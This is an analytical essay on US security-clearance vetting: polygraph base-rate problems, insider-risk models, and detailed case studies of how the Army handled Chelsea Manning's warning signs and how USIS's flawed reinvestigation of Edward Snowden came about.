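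In practice, agencies seem to have used a threshold closer to the second. The National Research Council cites a Defense Department report that 290 of 8,784 counterintelligence examinations, about 3%, produced a significant reaction or substantive information. The FBI's director said in 2002 that fewer than 1% of the 700 staff tested after Hanssen's arrest still had unresolved results. So few failures suggest that most spies who took these tests would have passed.

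This also limits what an agency can learn from a pass. At the second threshold, a pass reduces the chance that an employee is a spy only from one in 1,000 to one in 1,245. Yet officials at several agencies told the National Research Council of a widespread belief that someone who passes is "cleared" of suspicion. A pass at the first threshold reduces the chance to about a quarter of what it was, but the agency has to investigate 1,600 people.

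Repeated polygraphs help less than one might hope. The National Research Council thought that if Hanssen had taken three polygraphs during 15 years of spying, he would most likely never have been caught unless the test was unrealistically accurate. If each test had a 20% chance of detecting him and the results were independent, he would have had a 51% chance of passing all three. The results probably would not be independent, because a trait that helps someone pass once, such as a calm temperament, may well help again.

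### Research since 2003

Polygraph researchers still disagree about how accurate the test is. In *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019) reviewed the research published since the National Research Council's report and found that its quality had changed little. They accept that the test does better than chance but say its error rate is unknown. Iacono has long argued that a test no better than guessing could appear accurate in studies that rely on confessions. *Analyzing Iacono's Thought Experiment* (2019), published in the polygraph profession's journal, *Polygraph & Forensic Credibility Assessment*, argues in reply that he seems to have chosen his assumptions to fit his conclusion.

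Honts and colleagues defend the test with a much larger collection of 138 datasets. They put its accuracy at 0.91 on the same kind of index and found that it was more accurate in real cases, where people had more at stake, than in experiments. This is evidence against the complaint that laboratory experiments overstate the polygraph's accuracy, though field studies that rely on confessions could produce the same pattern. Honts and his colleague Handler both have professional ties to lie detection. Honts has researched the polygraph since 1980, and Handler worked for Converus, a company that sells lie-detection technology.

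The dispute matters a great deal in criminal cases but much less in screening. Honts and colleagues give a pooled sensitivity of 0.879 and a false-positive rate of 0.157, and warn against relying heavily on either because the studies used such different methods. At these rates, testing the same 10,000 employees would catch about nine of the ten spies but also fail about 1,570 loyal people, so only 0.6% of those who failed would be spies. Even that percentage may be too high, because Honts and colleagues left broad pre-employment screening out of their analysis.

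Newer work on screening still relies on simulations. Nelson, Handler and Morgan (2012) reported an accuracy of about 85% for a screening test that trainee examiners from two Iraqi agencies tried out in a mock espionage exercise. In 2018 the intelligence agencies' research arm announced a competition to create a common "ruler" for measuring how well such techniques work (Federal News Radio, *What current, hopeful federal employees should know about polygraphs*, 2018). The government evidently did not think it already had one, despite decades of routine polygraphs. Iacono's *Psychology and the lie detector industry* (2024) concludes that fifty years of research has not significantly improved lie detection, while the screening of government employees has increased.

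The Pentagon is spending $31 million on an updated polygraph, with plans that include AI scoring of the results and thermal cameras, according to Defense News' *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (2026). Earlier plans also included software to look for deception in speech. After Defense News asked about critics' concerns, the agency responsible said its current work did not involve chatbot-style models or analysis of faces and voices, but it did not address other software for finding deception in language.

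An official said in July that the models learned mainly from volunteers in laboratory studies, so they may have the same weakness as the older polygraph research. According to Defense News, research suggests that AI analysis of speech, voices or faces detects lies about as well as a coin toss.

### Deterrence and admissions

Some defenders of screening concede that the polygraph rarely exposes a spy directly. They say it discourages people from spying and unsuitable people from applying, and leads others to admit things that a background investigation would miss. These effects depend on what people believe about the test, so it doesn't have to be accurate to produce them. The National Research Council thought the polygraph probably had some value of this kind.

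There is reasonable evidence that people make admissions during polygraph tests. O'Neill (2026), who took about a dozen polygraphs and oversaw vetting during 27 years at the CIA, is sceptical of the test. But in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, he says he has known applicants to volunteer minor security breaches, undeclared relationships and decades-old drug use after an examiner hinted at an anomaly. Some of the 290 people in the Defense Department's figures also provided substantive information.

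It is less clear how much of this bears on espionage, or how much a good interviewer could have learned without the polygraph. An agency could test the second question by giving half its applicants the same interview without a polygraph and comparing what the two groups admitted.

The evidence on deterrence is weaker, and Hanssen's doubtful claim is about the most direct evidence available. The National Research Council was "struck by the lack of scientific evidence" on what makes deterrence work. A study would have to count people who decided not to spy, and few of them are likely to say so.

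The polygraph deters spying more if staff believe it works, but security officers who share that belief may relax other precautions. A spy who has already passed, as Ames had by 1986, also has less reason to fear the next test. An agency that uses the polygraph as a deterrent would do better to give a pass no weight when judging whether someone is a spy.

The Energy Department had planned or run a polygraph programme covering more than 20,000 employees, and cut it to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing fewer people produces fewer false alarms, but someone who fails is no more likely to be a spy unless spies are more common in the jobs still covered. They may be, since a foreign service would rather recruit someone with access to valuable secrets.

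### What researchers know about Americans who spied

An agency could instead look for the circumstances and behaviour that past spies had in common. The Defense Department's personnel security research centre, PERSEREC, has maintained a database on American spies since 1987. According to *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (Wood and Wiskoff, 1992), the database was meant to cover every American involved in espionage against the United States since that war, and to be used to look for themes and trends.

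Katherine Herbig, who designed the original project, wrote or co-wrote later reports in the series. The database included 173 people by the time of *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008), and *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) extended the period covered.

The collection of 173 cases is large for a crime this rare, but the information comes largely from open sources, so it favours spies whose cases became public. It covers little about people an agency quietly eased out, and nothing about uncaught spies. If careful spies show fewer warning signs and also escape more often, the signs will look more common in a database of known spies than they are among all spies.

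A collection like this can help distinguish people who join an agency intending to spy from those who turn later. Even a perfect entry check would catch only the first kind. Hanssen began spying almost four years after he joined the FBI. Aragoncillo had already passed secrets when he applied, so a better entry check could have caught him.

Other cases are harder to classify. Hanssen had been fascinated by espionage since his youth, and a researcher who knew he later became a spy could read an early intention into that fascination.

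Life events and motives are similarly hard to assess. Public records show when a spy divorced, but researchers have to interpret how the divorce affected his decision to spy. Evidence about motive often comes from the spy himself after his arrest, when he may want to look desperate or principled. Money, resentment and excitement can also motivate the same person, so a count of motives depends heavily on how researchers decide which one came first.

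### The critical path

Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers tried to put such factors in order. Their model, set out in 2015 in Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, borrows its name from a method that businesses and doctors use to work out how the steps in a process depend on one another. It treats an insider's betrayal as the result of risks that build up over time:

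- Personal predispositions, which the insider brings to the job. They include psychiatric problems, personality, earlier rule-breaking and risky social contacts.
- Stressors, which can be personal, professional or financial.
- Concerning behaviour, which other people at work can see.
- A poor response by the organisation, which ignores the behaviour or handles it in a way that makes matters worse.

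In *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security*, Shaw adds the "crime scripts" of past insiders, meaning the steps they took to carry out the act. The factors need not come in a fixed order. For example, a reprimand can be a stressor, and new stressors can arise at any point. Other circumstances can reduce the risk, so most people with some of these problems never commit such an act.

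The model's most useful feature is that it includes the employer's behavior. A supervisor can't change an analyst's childhood, but he can document a security breach or get help for someone in trouble. Hanssen fits the model easily, since he was insecure and in debt, and his managers excused his computer break-in.

That easy fit is also a reason for caution. Shaw and Sellers derived the model from studies and detailed case reports of hostile acts by insiders, according to the passage quoted by beSpacific, so it describes a pattern that those cases shared. Security analysts find the model convincing partly because it matches their experience, but their experience also consists largely of cases that ended badly.

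### Hindsight and the missing comparison group

Researchers who start with known spies can learn what share of spies had debts, which is the sensitivity in the formula above. They cannot learn the false-positive rate from spies alone, because it is the share of loyal employees who had debts. Polygraph studies, despite their faults, do test truthful people, so they can estimate a false-positive rate.

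Debt, drinking, divorce and resentment of the boss are common among people who never betray anyone. Suppose, using invented figures, that 40% of spies and only 10% of loyal employees have serious debts, which would make debt a fairly good warning sign. Among the same 10,000 employees, four spies and 999 loyal people would have serious debts. About 0.4% of those in debt would be spies, slightly worse than the polygraph's result at its more suspicious threshold.

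Supporters of the critical path can fairly reply that nobody should judge a person on one sign. Suppose that heavy drinking and a serious grievance are each as common as debt among both spies and loyal employees, and that the three occur independently within each group. Only about ten loyal employees in 10,000 would then have all three, and roughly 6% of the people with all three would be spies. They would make a much better list to investigate, but the list would include on average fewer than one of the ten spies, because only 6.4% of spies would have all three signs.

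The warning signs are also unlikely to be independent. A bad divorce can leave someone indebted, drunk and angry at work, and this overlap would put more loyal people on the list.

After an arrest, investigators interview the spy's colleagues, go through his bank accounts and read his old emails, and they will probably find something odd. Colleagues also remember small incidents differently once they know what he did. Investigators rarely examine a loyal employee's life this closely, so his oddities usually go unrecorded. When the FBI investigated Brian Kelley, who was innocent, investigators took his jogging map for evidence of espionage.

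A fair test would compare known spies with loyal employees who held similar jobs and clearances at the same time. Researchers would use only records made before each spy came under suspicion, and the people coding them would not know which belonged to spies. With perhaps ten loyal employees for every spy, researchers could estimate how much more common each sign was among the spies, and which combinations were worth a supervisor's attention. They would still need a separate estimate of how rare spies are to judge how likely a particular person showing a sign is to be a spy.

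Following new employees over time would avoid hindsight, but it would take a very large sample. If one in 1,000 turned out to be a spy, a study of 50,000 people would contain only 50 spies, and researchers would have to wait years for someone to catch them.

The PERSEREC database covers people who spied, and the case material behind the critical path covers hostile acts by insiders. Both can suggest what to look for, and it would be foolish to ignore them when an employee has unexplained cash or keeps breaking security rules. But neither includes a comparison group of innocent people, so they can't establish how many innocent people would show the same signs.

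An agency could fairly easily find out how common some warning signs are among loyal staff. Hanssen and Aragoncillo both searched the FBI's case system for their own names, which looks damning in hindsight. Some loyal staff presumably do the same out of curiosity or vanity, and the FBI could count them from its logs.

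## Chelsea Manning: supervisors' concerns and a clearance left in place, 2007 to 2010

Chelsea Manning showed several of the warning signs in Shaw and Sellers' critical-path model, and her US Army supervisors noticed them. They saw her scream at superiors, heard her say she felt watched, and wrote memos about her mental health. She kept her access to classified information until May 2010, by which time she had sent WikiLeaks more than 700,000 military and diplomatic files.

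Manning was an Army intelligence analyst, then known as Bradley. She announced that she was a woman in August 2013, a day after a court-martial sentenced her to 35 years in prison. President Obama commuted her sentence in 2017.

### The background investigation

Manning joined the Army in the autumn of 2007, aged 19, for a job that required Top Secret clearance and access to Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI). Prosecutors later offered the file from her clearance investigation as evidence, in an enclosure to the U.S. Army's *Prosecution Motion for Preliminary Ruling on Admissibility of Evidence* (2012). The first check covered only federal records, took six days and found nothing. Based on this check, the Army made her provisionally eligible for SCI on October 17, seven weeks before an investigator interviewed her, according to clearance records in another enclosure to the motion.

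On her SF-86 questionnaire, Manning answered no when asked whether, in the past seven years, she had been fired, had consulted anyone about her mental health, had used illegal drugs or had fallen far behind on a debt. On December 6 she told an investigator that a music shop had fired her in 2006 for missing her sales targets, and that she had left this off the form by mistake. She also said that her stepmother had once called the police and accused her of making threats, which Manning denied. She had left the house when the police asked her to. A bookkeeper at her old apartment block in Tulsa told investigators that Manning had moved out without notice and owed $1,472.51.

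The dismissal and the police call became known because Manning mentioned them in her interview. The shop's parent company confirmed only her dates of employment, and the local police had no record of her.

The investigators could not reach one of her references, or the head of a software company she had left after disagreeing with him. Her former neighbours in Oklahoma City had moved away. She had lived in Wales with her mother for nearly four of the previous seven years, but the file contains no interview with anyone there. It also contains none with her stepmother. Her father confirmed that Manning and her stepmother did not get along, but gave no details.

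During training, Manning told the investigator for her security clearance that she had a nerve disorder, could not carry out her physical duties and expected the Army to discharge her soon. A fellow trainee confirmed this, and both said that she had no disciplinary problems. The investigation closed on January 15, 2008. Manning stayed in the Army, however, and on October 6 its adjudicators found her eligible for access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI).

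Lieutenant General Robert Caslen later led the Army's own inquiry, called a 15-6 investigation. In *Specialist Advised Not to Deploy Bradley Manning*, Jaffe and Nakashima cite an official familiar with the inquiry who said it did not fault the decision to recruit Manning or to clear her. The official told them, "Something happened in his personal life after he joined the Army."

That seems a fair judgment of the original decision. Plenty of 19-year-olds have lost a shop job or left a landlord unpaid, and nothing in the file suggests that she would leak secrets. But the adjudicators took almost nine months to decide, and the file they had received described a recruit who was about to leave the Army. Unless someone had updated it, they were relying on outdated information.

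There is no sign that Manning ever took a polygraph. The investigation file lists none, and in January 2009 the polygraph field of her entry in the Pentagon's clearance database read "N/A". The entry alone is weak evidence, because the marital status field also read "N/A". A polygraph would probably not have helped when she joined, since she had no secrets to leak by then.

By January 2009 Manning was with the 10th Mountain Division at Fort Drum, New York, where her brigade's security manager nominated her for access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI). The manager certified that there was no known reason to refuse it and promised to report immediately if one emerged. Manning answered no to nine screening questions, including one about stress and counselling, and promised to tell the security office at once if any answer changed.

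The Army relied heavily on these promises, because a reinvestigation was not due for years.

### Warnings at Fort Drum

At Fort Drum, Manning threw chairs at colleagues and shouted at higher-ranking soldiers, according to press reports that the journalist Alexa O'Brien gathered in *Investigations* (2012). Her direct supervisor, whom O'Brien identifies as Staff Sergeant Kyle Balonek, advised against sending her to Iraq.

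Balonek declined to testify at the pre-trial hearing, but the defence had listed what it expected him to say. According to the list, he told Master Sergeant Paul Adkins, the senior sergeant in the brigade's intelligence section, in June or July 2009 that Manning's emotional problems made her unsuited to the Army, and he kept raising the matter every month. The list is a lawyer's summary with the names blacked out, and it may contain mistakes. In it, this witness joins the unit in May 2009, but Balonek's name appears on Manning's access papers from that January.

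A mental health specialist at the base also recommended that Manning not deploy, an official told Jaffe and Nakashima. A source familiar with her medical records said she had sought help mainly because a relationship was failing. The recommendation was not binding, because immediate commanders decide whether a soldier is fit for a war zone, and Manning's commanders sent her.

In September 2009 Manning missed the unit's morning exercise. Jihrleah Showman, a specialist who supervised her, went to find her, and Manning screamed and waved her arms in front of Showman and Adkins, according to ABC News' *Witness Describes Manning’s Erratic, Violent Behavior*. Another time, Manning told them both that she constantly felt paranoid and believed people were listening to her conversations. Showman recommended a formal punishment for the outburst, but to her knowledge no officer acted on the recommendation.

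The brigade was short of intelligence analysts. Two officials told the McClatchy newspapers that senior officers ignored the advice to leave Manning behind because they needed her skills and hoped to deal with her disciplinary problems in Iraq. Once she was there, each of her commanders assumed someone else was handling the problem.

Manning's superiors at Fort Drum argued about whether she should go to Iraq, but apparently nobody asked the adjudicators to review her clearance. They would have had grounds for a review, because the guidelines of the time listed violent, paranoid or emotionally unstable behaviour as a security concern, with or without a medical diagnosis. The shortage of analysts could explain why commanders wanted to take her, but it did not excuse anyone from reporting her behaviour to the security office.

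### Outbursts in Iraq

The brigade deployed in October 2009. In December Manning overturned a table while a sergeant, Daniel Padgett, was counselling her. According to Showman, Manning then moved towards an unattended rifle, and Padgett grabbed her from behind and dragged her to a chair. Manning again received no formal punishment.

That month Adkins disabled Manning's weapon because he was concerned about her mental health, according to her lawyer, David Coombs. But he let her keep working in the secure room, where analysts used the classified networks. Captain Steven Lim, who became the brigade's senior intelligence officer in February 2010, testified that he would have ended her access to the room if he had known the full details of the December incident.

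This was the Army's best chance to prevent the leaks. Manning told the court that she sent WikiLeaks the battlefield reports from Iraq and Afghanistan in early February 2010, a video of a Baghdad airstrike later that month, files on Guantanamo detainees in March, and the State Department's cables in April. If Adkins had told Lim's predecessor everything in December, and he had reacted as Lim says he would have, Manning could not have copied most of this material.

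Adkins wrote three memoranda about Manning's mental health over several months. O'Brien reports in *Witness* that, according to the defence's witness list, he told nobody who could have acted on his concerns. An official who knew of Caslen's findings said Adkins had kept extensive records but had neither disciplined Manning properly nor made her get help.

Balonek was the special security representative for the secure room, and his duties included reporting adverse information about cleared soldiers. According to the defence's list, he would admit that he never carried out those duties.

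On April 24, 2010, Manning emailed Adkins with the subject line "My problem". She attached a photograph of herself in a blonde wig and lipstick. She wrote that she had had "signs of it for a very long time", that she had hoped a military career would get rid of it, and that hiding it was now causing her great pain.

Adkins forwarded the email to Lim only in November, about six months after Manning's arrest. He testified that he had not thought it in the mission's interest to have a picture of one of his soldiers in drag "floating around", according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Sergeant Skewered on Pic of Manning in Women's Wear*. He also said that Manning's work was still helping the Army to fight Shia insurgents. Days after he received the email, he wrote in a memorandum that her instability might be a symptom of a deeper medical condition, "unknown at this time", but he left out the photograph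 and everything she had told him about her gender.

In May, Adkins found Manning curled up on the floor of a supply room with a knife beside her. She had carved "I want" into a chair. He talked to her for nearly an hour and then sent her back to her desk, which he later admitted was a mistake. Showman warned the night supervisor to expect more trouble. Hours later, Manning punched Showman in the face.

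This time the Army demoted Manning and removed her from the secure room. The clearance database changed more slowly. One printout from May 26, around the time of her arrest, still listed her access to SCI, though another from the same day did not.

### What honesty would have cost her

A soldier who told the Army what Manning told Adkins could expect to lose her job. The law known as "Don't Ask, Don't Tell" required the armed forces to discharge people who said they were gay or bisexual. A separate medical rule barred transgender people, grouping "transsexualism" with exhibitionism and voyeurism as "psychosexual conditions". Courthouse News concluded that if the email had circulated, Manning would almost certainly have lost her clearance and her place in the Army.

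The paperwork for her SCI access included a January 2009 request for the base's clinic to search her medical records for anything that bore on her suitability for a clearance. The request reinforced the message by listing "sexual perversion" along with drug abuse and excessive drinking.

The general rules for clearances were more lenient. Under a 1995 executive order, agencies were not to draw adverse conclusions solely from a person's sexual orientation or from their having received counselling. But the protection for sexual orientation could hardly help soldiers if disclosing their orientation led to discharge.

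Manning seems to have understood this. Showman testified that Manning was afraid of what mental health staff would find if she told them the truth, because they might remove her from the Army. In effect, the Army penalised a distressed soldier for answering honestly when questioned by the people best placed to help her, and then relied on her to report any stress or counselling to the security office.

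The penalty also gave Adkins a reason to keep the email to himself, because he would probably have lost an analyst whose work he valued if he had passed it on.

Manning's gender identity is not evidence about her loyalty. Security officials have long worried that an enemy could blackmail someone with a secret, and investigators in 2007 asked about blackmail in nearly every interview. No witness knew of anything that could be used against her. But a secret about her gender would have been useful to a blackmailer largely because the Army discharged people for being transgender.

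But her silence about her gender does not explain why she kept her access. Even without knowing about it, her supervisors could have reported that she had overturned a table and apparently gone for a rifle.

### The arguments at the court-martial

During sentencing, Coombs spent most of two days pressing Manning's supervisors to admit that they should not have let her deploy. The defence argued that the Army had seen an unstable soldier and should have withdrawn her clearance. This might persuade the judge that her superiors shared the blame, though it could not make her innocent.

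The prosecution answered that it was not unusual for the Army to deploy soldiers in emotional turmoil, and that this showed progress against the stigma around mental health. When a prosecutor asked, Adkins said he had still trusted Manning to do her job after the email.

The prosecution had a good point about stigma. If soldiers lose their clearances whenever they ask for help, fewer will ask, and the Army will know less about those who are struggling. But the defence was not relying only on Manning having sought help. An agency can protect people who see a counsellor and still suspend the access of someone who becomes violent at work.

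According to the Los Angeles Times' *Manning’s supervisor describes brawl, suspicions he was a spy*, Showman also testified for the prosecution that Manning had said before the deployment that the flag meant nothing to her. Showman said she had told her supervisors that Manning was a "possible spy". If so, they ignored a direct warning about Manning's loyalty.

The evidence for this is weak. Adkins did not remember any such report, although he had suffered memory loss after a fall. His June 2011 memorandum mentioned disloyal statements, but he wrote it a year after Manning's arrest and was recording what Showman had reminded him of. His December 2009 memorandum did not mention disloyalty. Other soldiers testified that they had never heard Manning say anything disloyal, and that the unit would have removed her at once if she had. Showman also had reason to dislike Manning, who had punched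 her and filed a complaint accusing her of using an anti-gay slur.

Manning gave a different explanation in a statement to the court in February 2013, saying that she wanted the American public to see what the wars were like and to debate them. Some evidence from before her arrest became a public cause supports this. Sergeant Lorena DeFrank, who served with her, told investigators that Manning had described feeling a "burden" after watching the video of the Baghdad airstrike, which killed two Reuters employees and other civilians. At sentencing, Manning apologised for the harm she had caused and said that her personal difficulties did not excuse it.

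Coombs's argument and Manning's own account partly conflict. If she leaked the files because of what she had read in them, a calm analyst with the same opinions might have leaked them too, and supervisors would have had no outbursts to report. The Army could have stopped Manning by suspending her access in December, but it would have done so because she was violent, not because anyone foresaw a leak. Nobody has established whether distressed soldiers are more likely than others to disclose secrets.

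### Music discs and missing controls

In 2008, before Manning had access to SCI, the Army's counterintelligence centre (ACIC) assessed WikiLeaks as a potential threat to the security of the Army's information and operations. Prosecutors used the assessment as an exhibit at Manning's trial.

But soldiers in Manning's unit could bring compact discs into the secure room to listen to music, and she copied classified files onto discs. The network did not enforce the "need to know" rule, so although she was supposed to be analysing Shia insurgents in Baghdad, she could also download reports from American embassies around the world.

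Captain Thomas Cherepko, who was responsible for the brigade's information security, received a letter from Caslen for failing to ensure that the room was properly certified. He had told the inquiry that "we were given just enough knowledge to screw things up", according to notes that O'Brien cites. In an online chat, Manning described the same place as having "weak servers, weak logging, weak physical security".

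An official told Jaffe and Nakashima that proper procedures would have made the leaks impossible. That may be too strong, because a determined authorised user can usually find some way to take information out. But a ban on discs would have removed the easiest way to copy hundreds of thousands of files, and an alert on very large downloads might have led someone to ask why an analyst of Iraqi insurgents wanted the files. These controls would have worked the same way whether Manning was distressed, angry or acting on principle.

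In May 2010 Manning told Adrian Lamo, a former hacker she had met online, what she had done. Lamo reported her to the federal authorities, and the Army arrested her later that month.

### Fifteen people disciplined, and a new order

The Secretary of the Army ordered Caslen's inquiry in December 2010 and asked, among other things, whether Manning's superiors had missed warning signs. One official who knew of the findings described "serious leadership failures" and gross negligence in her supervision. In December 2011 an Army spokesman said the Army had taken "appropriate action" against 15 people whom Caslen had identified. The Army did not name them or say what each had done.

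Some of the penalties became public at the hearings. The Army demoted Adkins to sergeant first class after a board found him derelict in his duties. He has since retired. Lim received a letter admonishing him for not knowing more about how Adkins handled discipline. He replied that Adkins had never told him about the email.

According to the Washington Free Beacon's *Inside the Ring*, the report the Army later released on the investigation identified lapses in security and personnel procedures and described a cultural divide between Army leaders and younger soldiers. That divide may have made Manning harder for her superiors to understand, but it does not explain why Adkins kept so much from his captain.

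The wider response was Executive Order 13587, which President Obama signed in October 2011. It required every agency that operates or uses classified computer networks to set up an insider threat programme to detect and prevent harm by its own staff. It also created a task force, led by the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, to write a common policy and minimum standards within a year.

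The standards, which followed in November 2012, required agencies to monitor what users do on classified networks and to bring together information from security, personnel and counterintelligence offices so that someone could consider it as a whole. (Automated checks on clearance holders' financial and criminal records were a separate reform.) Network monitoring could have flagged Manning's downloads without her supervisors' help. An insider threat office could have connected the outbursts, the disabled weapon and the specialist's advice, but only if someone in the unit had reported them.

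The order did not change the rules on who could serve. "Don't Ask, Don't Tell" had ended a few weeks earlier, but the medical ban on transgender soldiers remained, so a soldier in Manning's position still had good reason to say nothing.

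## Edward Snowden: the 2011 reinvestigation and the contractor behind it

Edward Snowden began copying files in bulk from National Security Agency (NSA) networks on July 12, 2012, nine months after Executive Order 13587 required agencies to set up insider threat programmes. By then he had gone through two background investigations and passed at least two polygraphs. The CIA had also refused him access to its information, but the NSA apparently did not know that.

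The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) is the fullest public account of Snowden's career, and it is hostile to him. To avoid interfering with a future trial, committee staff did not interview Snowden, his NSA co-workers or his supervisors. They instead spoke to officials who had read reports of interviews with those colleagues. The dates of his vetting come from agency records and seem reliable. His defenders contest much of what the committee says about his character.

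### From a reception desk to Booz Allen

Snowden first received a Top Secret clearance for a job as a security guard at a University of Maryland language research centre. The table shows the checks and decisions that followed.

| Date | Check or decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Background investigation and polygraph for the university job | Cleared; one woman who knew him advised against it, but a counsellor recommended him without reservation |
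| August 2006 | Evaluation on moving from a contractor to the CIA's own staff | Hired |
| March–April 2009 | The NSA looked him up in the intelligence agencies' shared clearance database before he joined Perot Systems, a contractor that Dell then bought | No adverse information; access approved |
| Autumn 2010 | The CIA considered giving him access for a new Dell job | Refused because of an entry in the same database |
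| May 2011 | Reinvestigation by the contractor USIS | No adverse information |
| Early 2012 | NSA counterintelligence polygraph | Inconclusive at first, passed at the second attempt |
| March 2013 | Booz Allen Hamilton hired him as an analyst | More access to NSA documents |

The entry that troubled the CIA appeared about three weeks after the NSA checked the database on March 31, 2009. At the time, the system did not alert agencies when a person's entry changed, so the NSA's result soon went out of date. The committee says it is unclear whether the NSA would have treated Snowden differently if it had known about the entry.

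The government has kept the content of the entry secret. Marcy Wheeler, a journalist who annotated the committee's findings in emptywheel's *Working Thread*, thinks the entry does not look very serious. But the CIA refused Snowden access because of it, and Dell had to put him on leave for three months until the company found him a job that needed no clearance. If the NSA checked the database again before he moved to its Hawaii site in 2012, the entry did not prevent the move.

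Snowden's 2012 polygraph adds little evidence. The first result was inconclusive, and NSA security staff learned nothing further from it. He passed the retest months before the bulk copying began, so he may have had no disclosure to lie about at the time.

Anonymous sources told Reuters that Booz Allen had noticed discrepancies in Snowden's résumé before hiring him, according to Government Executive's *Snowden's Resumé Raised Questions, but Booz Allen Hired Him Anyway* (2013).

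### What the reinvestigation missed

Snowden's reinvestigation was due in the autumn of 2010, around the time the CIA turned him away. It went to U.S. Investigations Services (USIS), a private company that had once been the investigations branch of OPM, the federal personnel office. In August 2013 Frank Montoya Jr., the National Counterintelligence Executive, reviewed USIS's investigation and found it incomplete. The Wall Street Journal obtained his findings, and Hot Air's *Edward Snowden's background security check was grossly inadequate* (2013) quotes the Journal's article at length.

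Most of what USIS learned came from Snowden, his mother and his girlfriend. It also spoke to a recent supervisor and a co-worker, who had seen little of him. The two accounts of the file differ on his references. The House Intelligence Committee says he listed only his mother and girlfriend, and that investigators found nobody else. The Journal says he listed his girlfriend and two other people. USIS could not reach one of them and did not record whether it had tried to reach the other.

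Investigators should also have interviewed two neighbours from Snowden's most recent home of six months or more, which was in Japan, but they interviewed none, according to Business Insider India's *Contractor Tasked With Checking Out Edward Snowden's Background Completely Bungled The Investigation* (2014). Snowden said only his girlfriend could confirm he had lived there, because his assignment was classified.

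Snowden gave a similar reason for not naming anyone from the CIA. Montoya accepted that classified work can be hard to check, but the file showed no attempt to verify Snowden's claims independently. USIS did not confirm his CIA employment through personnel records or speak to his former supervisors there. Since the CIA had refused him access only months earlier, this was probably the most damaging gap in the file.

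Snowden also described a past security violation, but neither USIS nor anyone else checked his account. The supervisor mentioned that Snowden had made an unreported trip to India, but USIS did not follow up, and the final report did not establish why he went.

At a hearing recorded in the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Insider Threat to Homeland Security* (2014), Representative Peter King asked why nobody had sent the file back to the investigator. The question is fair, because an adjudicator who read the file carefully would have seen the gaps. WAMC's *DOJ Alleges Fraudulent Security Checks by Firm That Vetted Snowden* (2014) reports that USIS said the government had raised no objections at the time. If so, the officials who accepted the file share the blame.

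### How USIS made money from unfinished cases

OPM paid USIS 90% of the price of a case when the company submitted it and the remaining 10% when it formally closed. A USIS reviewer was supposed to check the quality of the work before each submission. According to the House Oversight Committee's Democratic staff, the company allegedly skipped this step to bring in revenue faster, a practice its employees called "dumping".

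Blake Percival, who oversaw 350 USIS employees, sued the company in 2011 and said it had fired him for refusing to dump cases. He alleged that USIS had not investigated some cases at all. The Justice Department took up his case and in January 2014 filed its own complaint, which alleged that USIS had dumped at least 665,000 investigations between March 2008 and September 2012, about 40% of its total for that period.

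OPM nearly found out in April 2011, a month before USIS completed Snowden's reinvestigation, when it wrote to ask how four USIS employees had released 13,113 reports in a single week. The company's vice president of field operations blamed a gap in OPM's systems. OPM gave USIS $4.3 million in incentive awards for that fiscal year.

Under a second contract, USIS also helped OPM process finished investigations. According to the Justice Department, USIS staff worked out which types of case OPM was likely to examine and avoided dumping those. At least 75% of senior executives' bonuses depended on earnings and revenue, which gave them a personal reason to keep both high.

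OPM's final checks on the work may not have been careful either. Its inspector general found that one USIS employee reviewed 15,152 cases in a month during fiscal 2013, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Someone working eight hours a day for 22 days would have had about 42 seconds per case.

The company said the allegations concerned a small group of people and did not reflect its record. Twenty-four officials left, including the chief executive. In August 2015 the Justice Department announced a settlement in which USIS and its bankrupt parent company gave up at least $30 million that they said OPM owed them. The settlement did not establish that they were liable.

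There is no public evidence that Snowden's file was among the 665,000. It falls within the period, and a file picked at random had about a 40% chance of being one of them. But USIS allegedly chose which types of case to dump, and nobody has published a separate figure for Top Secret reinvestigations, so we can infer little about his file from that percentage. In 2013 the company said the inquiry into its work was unrelated to Snowden, according to Government Executive's *Snowden’s Background Check Deemed Inadequate* (2013).

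### A difficult colleague

In November 2006, less than three months after joining the CIA's staff, Snowden complained to its inspector general that his supervisors were targeting him unfairly. He had surveyed his fellow trainees about morale and pay, and sent his concerns to one of the agency's ten most senior executives. The inspector general's office suggested he contact the ombudsman, and Snowden soon withdrew the complaint.

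On Snowden's first posting abroad, his supervisor called him "an energetic officer" but said he often took advice badly and lacked maturity. The supervisor recorded six counselling sessions between October 2007 and April 2008. That September he asked to leave the posting early. When his managers refused, he flew back to Washington anyway for medical appointments, and they recommended that he not return.

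In Hawaii, Snowden's supervisors found his work adequate but said he was chronically late. Co-workers described him as smart, arrogant and introverted. In June 2012 he installed a software patch that crashed servers at several NSA sites. A manager sent round a sarcastic email asking who was responsible. Snowden replied, accusing him of "finger-pointing", and copied in an executive several levels up. The NSA official in charge of Snowden's contract told him this was totally unacceptable. Snowden apologised to the manager a few days later, and the manager accepted.

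Snowden began his bulk copying less than three weeks after this reprimand. The House Intelligence Committee stresses this timing, and resentment may have played some part. But he thought the government had overreached on surveillance well before the quarrel over the patch. The committee also reports that a co-worker from his earlier posting with Dell, which ended in 2010, remembered him saying so.

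His managers seem to have regarded him as a difficult technician, and none of this conduct points clearly to a leak. Snowden has largely not disputed that description. "Was I pain in the ass to work with? Perhaps; many technologists are," he wrote after the full review came out, according to The Intercept.

A more telling sign came in 2012, when a fellow systems administrator noticed that Snowden's personal network drive held far more data than most people's and asked him why. Snowden's explanation fitted his job, which involved moving large numbers of files between servers. The copying set off no alerts for the same reason. He also persuaded several colleagues to give him their security credentials, according to the committee, and one of them later lost his clearance.

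### The committee's charges and the replies

Barton Gellman, one of four journalists to whom Snowden gave NSA documents, answered the committee's summary in The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report* in September 2016, three months before the declassified full version appeared. The Intercept's *House Intel Panel Blasts Snowden in New Report* (2016) and emptywheel's *Why Is HPSCI’s Snowden Report So Inexcusably Shitty?* later raised more objections. Gellman was writing a book about Snowden, and two of The Intercept's founders had also received his documents, so these critics had a stake in the dispute too.

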